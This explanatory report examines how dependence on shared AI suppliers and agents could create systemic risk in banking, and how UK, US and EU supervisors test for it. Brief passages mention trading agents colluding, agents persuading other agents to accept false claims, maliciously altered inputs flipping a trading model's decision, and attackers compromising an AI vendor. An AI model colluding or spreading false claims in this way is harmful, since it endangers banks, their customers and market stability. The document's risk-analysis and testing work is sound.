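An AI supplier can fail visibly, when its service stops, or silently, when it keeps running but gives wrong answers that banks continue to act on. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and the international Financial Stability Board have named dependence on a few suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk.

The obvious protection against an outage is a backup, but a backup can make silent errors more dangerous. Gupta gives the example of eight equal groups of banks, each of which uses a different AI service. The services' errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the average error is then the sum of the squared market shares:

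8 × (1/8)² = 0.125

If four services fail and all their customers switch to the same surviving one, that service has five-eighths of the market, and the variance rises to (5/8)² + 3 × (1/8)² = 0.44. If the customers instead spread evenly over the four survivors, the variance would be 0.25. Every bank still has a working service in both cases, so checking availability would not reveal the difference.

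Spreading customers across services helps less when the services make similar mistakes, as language models often do. With an error correlation of 0.8, the two variances become 0.89 and 0.85.

Gupta also gave 256 portfolio calculations to four older OpenAI models, then fed their errors into 60 artificial networks of 48 institutions with invented balance sheets. Choosing backups according to the models' errors and the institutions' effect on prices lowered the measured risk by 3.3% (interval 2.1% to 4.6%), compared with assigning an equal number of institutions to each model. The improvement is small but probably real in these networks.

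### Payments that wait for other payments

Large payments between banks usually go through a real-time gross settlement system, such as the Bank of England's. The system settles each payment individually, using money the paying bank holds at the central bank. Banks keep less money there than they pay out in a day because they expect to reuse what they receive.

Suppose bank A owes 10 to bank B, B owes 10 to bank C, and C owes 10 to A. If only A has money, 10 in its account is enough to settle all three debts in turn. But if A's software withholds the first payment, nothing settles, although no bank has lost any capital. A contagion model that counts only losses would not show this failure.

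Banks may soon delegate decisions about managing their money for payments during the day to AI. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2026) examines how far generative AI can help with this task.

Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists uncertainty about payments, hoarding of money and failed settlement as the ways a cyber incident can deepen a crisis. An attack that would be an expensive nuisance on a calm day would have amplified the crisis on 16 March 2020, during the rush for cash at the start of the pandemic. In the three-bank example, the model error is likewise harmless unless A fails at about the same time.

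### From a possible loss to a test

Tracing a failure through these channels requires a hazard analysis to identify the dangerous actions an AI component could take, tests to measure how often it takes them, and a contagion model to estimate the effects on other banks.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis from safety engineering. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes its four steps, with the wrongful denial of welfare benefits as an example of a loss:

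1. Ask the people affected which losses matter.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. Identify the actions that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could occur and lead to a loss.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide when to release payments. The bank's treasurer sets the agent's limits, the settlement system carries out its orders, and the agent receives information about balances and incoming payments. One loss to prevent is the bank failing to pay other banks on time. The agent's actions can be unsafe in four ways, and each suggests a test.

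| Problem | Example | Test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | It holds a payment that another bank urgently needs | Share of urgent payments it releases when balance data is late or missing |
| Wrong action | It pays the same bill twice | Share of planted duplicates that it releases |
| Wrong timing | It releases a payment after the deadline | Delays on days with twice the usual volume |
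| Wrong duration | It goes on holding payments after an alarm has ended | Time until payments resume |

The fourth step is to look for causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes physical faults, unsafe inputs and assumptions that are no longer true. Some inputs may be wrong because somebody has manipulated them. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices, through bad luck or malice, could flip a trading model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The bank can therefore test the agent on altered data and measure how often its decision changes. The analysis also has to cover the safeguards, since an employee who is supposed to review held payments may be too busy to do so.

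A loss can also occur when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. Suppose the agents of banks A, B and C all sensibly wait for incoming money before they pay. Each agent passes its own test, but together they never settle any payments. A bank could find this problem by including the other banks in its diagram of the control structure, then test for it by running several agents in one simulated payment system.

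### From test results to probabilities

The next task is to estimate how likely the dangerous sequence is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of estimate to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, whose analysts divided an accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities.

The calculation can go badly wrong if the events are related. Suppose the payment agent has a serious fault on one day in 1,000, and the banking system is under severe stress on one day in 100. If these are independent, they coincide on one day in 100,000, or about once in 400 years, assuming 250 trading days a year. But stressed days differ from the data developers used to train and test the agent. If it has a fault on one stressed day in 20, the two coincide on one day in 2,000, or about once in eight years.

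Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for such cases, because these diagrams make each event's probability depend on what has happened before. A modeller can update them with new test results or incidents. Good values for all the conditional probabilities are hard to find, and often have to come from experts. The bank's tests can't supply the figure for stressed days unless they recreate such days.

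### A model of a compromised AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates the whole path from an AI vendor to bank failures. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. The model contains 60 invented AI vendors and 220 invented banks, with 2,476 service links between vendors and banks and 1,400 debts between banks. The largest vendor serves 194 of the banks.

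In the simulation, an attacker compromises one vendor. Each day, the problem can spread to other vendors that share a customer with an affected vendor, and each affected vendor has a chance of recovering. Customers of affected vendors become more impaired over time, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and badly impaired banks cause losses at the banks exposed to them. The table gives average results.

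| Vendor compromised first | Vendors affected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that fail | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Moderately critical | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The largest loss equals about a quarter of the capital of all the simulated banks. Compromising two of the most critical vendors together raises it to $3,021 billion, while compromising ten minor vendors at once causes almost no loss. If the most critical vendor takes twice as long to repair its system, the average loss rises to $2,342 billion.

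Losses also depend on the number of debts between banks. With 50% more debts, the smallest loss among the worst 5% of runs is 31% higher, and with 50% fewer it is 22% lower. More links can divide a small loss among more banks, but they also carry a large loss further through the network.

Leytes states that the data do not represent any real country or vendor and that none of the numbers is a forecast. Even the ranking of scenarios depends on strong assumptions. With the chosen settings, one compromised vendor would infect about 23 others before recovering, if all the others were still vulnerable. The infection spreads this fast only because the vendors share customers, but a faulty update at a fraud-screening company would not normally damage a separate company's credit model just because one bank uses both.

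The step from operational trouble to financial loss is even less certain. The formula is

loss to the exposed bank = amount of the exposure × haircut × other bank's impairment

The haircut is the share of the exposure assumed to be lost. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 13.5 has an exposure of 50 to an impaired bank. If the haircut is 0.4 and the impairment is 0.6, the first bank loses 12. The model also lowers the loss that a bank can survive, to allow for forced sales. If it lowers this limit by 20%, from 13.5 to 10.8, the first bank fails. It would fail even though the impaired bank had never missed a payment and may only have had trouble with its fraud checks.

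The model also treats an outage, a corrupted model and stolen data alike once they reach the banks. But an outage could delay payments within minutes, while a corrupted credit model might cause losses over several months. A supervisor would need a separate formula for each type of failure, based on past incidents.

### A theory of shared AI failures

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives general results about large populations of agents rather than simulating particular banks. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity.

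Their basic result concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose each agent has ordinary losses that average 2, plus a 1% chance of a serious fault that costs 100. Its average loss is 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3. If thousands of agents have these faults independently, the average loss per agent is close to 3 even in the worst 5% of periods. If they share a model and all have the fault together, then

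average loss per agent in the worst 5% = 2 + 100 × 0.01/0.05 = 22

Adding more agents with the same model does not lower this figure. The figure resembles the floor that Ross and colleagues found for trading errors, but it applies to rare disasters rather than everyday variation.

For faults that spread from agent to agent, Nagaraj and Lee use the branching ratio, the average number of agents to which one faulty agent passes the problem. An outbreak can grow only if this number is above 1. Technical links and persuasive messages both contribute:

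branching ratio = technical links × chance of transmission + message links × chance of persuasion

If a failing agent has eight technical links, each with a 10% chance of transmitting the failure, it will pass the failure to 0.8 other agents on average. If four other agents also read its messages and each has a 10% chance of accepting a false claim, it will affect another 0.4 on average. The failure can grow because the total, 1.2, is above one. A bank that checked only its software connections would find 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the failure would die out.

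Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible shared failures, and they recommend preventing such failures or reducing dependence on a single model. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that a review cannot stop an irreversible action in time, which would not hold for a bank that makes its agent wait for approval before every large payment.

| | Vendor model | Theory of agent populations |
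|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Links between vendors and banks, debts, capital, repair times | Chance and size of a shared fault, links between agents |
| Main result | One highly connected vendor can cause bank failures | More agents do not dilute a shared fault |
| Illustrative parameters | All of them, including the network | All of them |
| Missing evidence | How far real operational trouble causes financial losses | How often real shared faults occur and what they cost |

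The theory's result holds for any values that meet its assumptions, so it is useful for deciding what to measure. Leytes's model is better for comparing particular interventions, such as faster repairs, but its results depend more on invented details.

### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

A test of the AI component gives a range of possible error rates, and the estimate for the whole system should keep that range. Return to the three banks after A's failure, when B and C can each absorb a further loss of only 1 if C recovers nothing from B. Each bank has used the shared model to value loans worth 100. In a test of 200 loans, the model was wrong about three, or 1.5%. If the bank loses half the value of each misjudged loan,

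loss per bank = 100 × 1.5% × 50% = 0.75

Both banks could fail. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.5% to 4.3%, so the loss could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2, and both banks fail if it exceeds 1. An analyst who passed on only the 1.5% estimate would hide this possibility, because both banks seem safe at that rate.

The assumption that half the value is lost is uncertain too. Suppose the true share could be anything from 20% to 100%.

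| Test | Range of error rates (%) | Loss if half the value is lost | Loss if 20% to 100% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 200 loans | 0.5–4.3 | 0.3–2.2 | 0.1–4.3 |
| 30 errors in 2,000 loans | 1.1–2.1 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–2.1 |

Testing ten times as many loans gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate, but the loss in the last column could still be anywhere from a fifth of what the banks can absorb to twice what they can absorb. Combining the extremes somewhat exaggerates the likely range. A simulation that drew values at random from both ranges would better estimate the probabilities, but the analyst would first have to decide how likely each loss share is.

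Mapping model errors to bank losses is usually the weakest step in the chain. The bank can repeat a component test, and supervisors can collect data on debts and capital, but the loss from a wrong answer depends on how much money was involved, how soon somebody noticed and whether other firms reacted. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly argues that good results for each part of a single system do not guarantee a good result for a complete run. Wang and Saxena found no study that measured how far a compromised AI trading agent moves a market in which other AI agents trade.

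When nobody knows the loss share, the analyst can calculate the value at which the conclusion changes. At an error rate of 1.5%, B and C fail if misjudged loans lose more than two-thirds of their value. The bank can compare that threshold with its records of past loan losses, which is easier than estimating the probability of a crisis.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest checking the whole chain by estimating the system's risk in two ways. One estimate would start from the design of the agents and their safeguards, and the other from broad indicators, such as the number of firms that share a model, fitted to past incidents. If the two estimates disagree, at least one probably leaves out a channel. To make the comparison, banks would need to record what each AI error cost, how long it went unnoticed and which firms it affected.

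## What do banks and financial supervisors test for now?

Banks have tracked errors in their statistical models for many years. For example, after using a model to predict which borrowers will default, a bank compares the predictions with what happened. This is part of model risk management, in which a bank identifies and checks the models that could cost it money. Because this process covers one bank's models at a time, supervisors have also started to study what many firms' AI agents might do together.

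### Checking a model inside the bank

The bank starts with an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing, then sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases this ranking on a model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much of the business depends on its output. A model that helps set the capital for $20 billion of mortgages would get close scrutiny. The bank might check a model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch only occasionally, to make sure nobody has started using it for something more important.

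Next, validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions and compare its output with real results. They need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to do so objectively, and enough influence in the bank to get it changed. The bank usually validates a model before first using it, but in an urgent case it may start using the model earlier, with tighter limits. It then monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because customers, products and markets change. If 3% of borrowers default in a year for which the model predicted 2%, the bank may adjust the model or build a new one.

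On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had set out their approach since 2011, with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that forecasts bond prices, but not an AI agent that reads the forecast and places orders. The bank has to work out controls for the agent from its general risk policies. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announces a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)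 still described that request as planned.

British banks follow principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued in 2023 as SS1/23. The principles apply whatever technology a model uses. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that they deliberately include factors relevant to AI. In October 2025, the regulator discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply the principles to AI, including how to rank AI models, explain their output and validate them independently.

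SR 26-2 also asks a bank to look for data, assumptions or methods that several of its models share. If eight models use the same house-price figures, an error in those figures affects all eight. But a bank's validators see only its own models, so they can't measure errors it shares with other banks.

Models from outside suppliers are harder to check because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, surveyed 196 firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 105 most detailed responses and 53% of the most important ones. For those important systems, 81% of respondents relied on assurances from the supplier and on contracts, which may compensate a bank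 for a fault but won't detect it.

### What practitioners said at the Turing workshop

On the day the American guidance came out, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, held a workshop with the FCA on testing newer AI systems. More than 30 people took part, from the regulators and firms such as Barclays, HSBC and Morgan Stanley. *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (Goel, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous poll.

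Participants thought that stress tests and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system fail, revealed more about how an agent would behave in use than benchmarks or sandbox trials. The options did not include live testing. Participants thought the most underestimated risk was failures that become visible only in live, connected systems, with other risks close behind. They also expected banks, regulators and academics to disagree most about how much evidence is enough.

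If 30 people answer a question and half choose the same option, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. A risk that finished slightly ahead of the others may not be the industry's most common worry. The participants were also invited guests, with a slight skew towards risk, compliance and technical jobs. The poll usefully lists what experienced practitioners worry about, but it can't show that stress tests predict failures better than benchmarks do. That would require comparing test results with later performance.

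A panel of three current and former heads of model risk management said that even a 5% error rate would be huge in some uses. They said that testing every use of an agent exhaustively is impractical, and that people can't write or review enough test cases by hand. They valued benchmarks mainly as a check of minimum functions. They thought it more important to build new tests quickly, because business teams may bypass validators who take too long.

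Some participants doubted that multi-agent systems matter much in practice, because they are hard to get working, may be no more useful than simpler designs, and could become unnecessary as single models improve. This is a reasonable objection to building a team of agents inside one bank. It is a weaker objection to testing a whole market, because a bank with only one agent still trades with other firms' agents. In the live cryptocurrency trial, the agents rushed into the same token even though they were not working as a team.

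### From a parliamentary request to the Bank's experiments

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests of the whole market, to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It described the Bank's current approach as "wait and see". The committee also asked the finance ministry to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

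Breeden rejected that description in the Bank's reply of 1 April. The letter agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI, but it didn't promise a dedicated one. It listed three other projects:

- an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets
- AI scenarios for existing cyber and operational tests
- simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might herd

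The Bank's evidence suggested firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but the letter warned that the risks could grow quickly. The ministry had not yet designated any supplier. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the committee then criticised the ministry for failing to commit to the deadline.

By June, the simulation work had begun. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) described experiments with the BIS and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, on which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Under the plan in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models and simple rule-based programs will each manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare how they divide their money and respond to limits. The rule-based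 programs are a more demanding baseline than the random traders in Ross and colleagues' simulation. BIS also plans to examine behaviour under stress, test interventions and publish a proof-of-concept report.

In the speech, Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse, but did not propose one. The flash crash of 2010 offers some support for the idea, since the five-second pause in futures trading came after the disruption had spread to other markets. But a halt across all markets could stop a healthy bank from selling assets when it urgently needs cash.

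In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario. In these exercises, financial firms work through a crisis over several rounds and learn how others have reacted. The article relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision. The current exercise covers private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges. Its imagined recession already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests AI as an investment and provides little information about AI as a trader.

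### What the Bank said in November

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He did not call for new regulations. According to Legal 500's summary, the speech treats AI agents as a new case of an old problem, in which someone who acts for others may not do what they want.

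The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important work still limited. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

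In the survey conducted with the FCA, 80% of the firms that gave detailed answers used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey counted firms, not the money their agents control, so even two firms could matter if they trade on a large scale.

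### What has run and what is planned

The November report also confirmed plans for a test involving frontier AI (the most capable models). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the test and several related exercises. The table shows their status at the beginning of December 2026.

| Exercise | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider | None directly, though many AI services run on such clouds | Run in October 2026 |
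| System-wide exercise on private markets | An investment that loses value | Under way, due to finish in 2027 |
| Project Logos | A portfolio manager in a simulated market | Under way |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Part of several cyber incidents at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | A cause of disrupted services | Planned for 2027 |
| Next system-wide exercise | Possibly a cause of market turmoil | Undecided |

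Project Logos is the only confirmed exercise in the table that examines AI as a trader, and it uses simulated funds. None of the others tests real firms' trading agents in a sell-off, which would most closely match the Treasury Committee's request.

The tests emphasize cyber risk because AI cyber attacks are possible now, while most autonomous trading is still to come. In her June speech, Breeden called AI's growing ability to carry out such attacks the most immediate concern, and 88% of firms in the survey expected it to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A cyber test can also reveal weaknesses that would matter in a market crisis, such as slow recovery or reliance on a single supplier, but not whether agents that are working properly would all sell the same bond.

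### Live testing by the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA works with individual firms through its AI Lab. In the AI Live Testing scheme, firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support, while the Supercharged Sandbox lets them experiment at an earlier stage. The FCA told members of Parliament in October that applications to the lab and the sandbox had risen by about 50% in a year and included several pilots of agents that make payments.

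FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from the scheme, ordinary supervision and talks with industry. One firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of customers, who found it clearer. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) contrasts this with firms that assumed their AI's output was clear and never checked. Others installed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to report a problem or challenge a decision.

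Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and notes that the FCA presents its examples as illustrative. The examples are useful to a bank designing its own controls, but they can't show how often live testing catches failures that earlier tests missed. Measuring that would require figures on how many systems entered the scheme, which tests they had already passed and what went wrong in live use.

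The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep a fallback and know how much they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms will have to report significant AI failures and near-misses too, and these reports could supply some of the missing data on what AI errors cost. A weakness of the fallback requirement is that each firm chooses its own fallback, so many may choose the same backup model, as in Gupta's example.

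### Other supervisors

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter reports that they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The board can't enforce them, so their effect depends on national supervisors.

American officials describe much the same dangers as the British. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November of herding, market manipulation by self-learning programs, and faster bank runs as agents quickly move customers' money. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, though many were thinking of cyber attacks or a fall in AI shares. Given these concerns, it is striking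 that SR 26-2 excludes agents, even if the planned request for information eventually fills the gap.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain important financial firms to let testers attack their live systems, normally at least once every three years. These attacks can expose weaknesses in a firm's AI along with the rest of its technology, but they don't test how trading agents react to falling prices. The Bundesbank and the BIS's Eurosystem Centre are studying that question in Project Logos.

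In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would have financial firms keep an inventory of their AI, rank each use by importance and apply controls throughout its life. The proposal is close to traditional model risk management and, like it, treats each firm separately. Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI and agents.

### Does AI need its own stress tests?

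One argument against new measures is that existing rules already cover AI. British regulators judge firms by outcomes, so a bank that harms customers or takes reckless risks is responsible whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI agent made the decision. The FCA told members of Parliament in October that it was not asking for new powers. Hall's comparison with human traders also supports this argument, since banks already use limits, supervision and audits to control people who trade with the bank's money.

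There is also the practical objection that few firms give agents much autonomy, so a supervisor who tests too early would have to guess how future agents will behave. Simulations are a poor guide to the size of a crash, as Wang and Saxena's market showed. A bank that built capital against such a guess might prepare for the wrong event.

Supporters of AI-specific tests can reply that responsibility within each firm doesn't prevent losses that firms cause together while each follows its own rules. In June, Breeden acknowledged that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic. A system-wide exercise also takes many months, and firms could give their agents more authority before it ends. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants more extensive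 testing of AI models before and after their release.

A supervisor could accept much of the first argument and still run the tests, because Hall's point was about regulations and the Treasury Committee asked for stress tests. The case for a system-wide test is strongest for correlated trading, which no firm can examine alone, and weaker for faults in a single firm's agent, which the firm's own validators are better placed to find.

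The Bank could test correlated trading with firms' actual agents, so it would not have to guess how they behave. It could send every participating firm the same news and falling prices, and each firm could pass them to a copy of its agent in a sandbox. The firms would return the resulting orders, and the Bank would calculate new prices and begin the next round. The Bank would still have to assume how strongly orders move prices, and firms would need their suppliers' permission to run the models this way. Because so few autonomous agents are in use, a first trial would reveal little about the size of a future crash, but it would show whether firms can produce the data.
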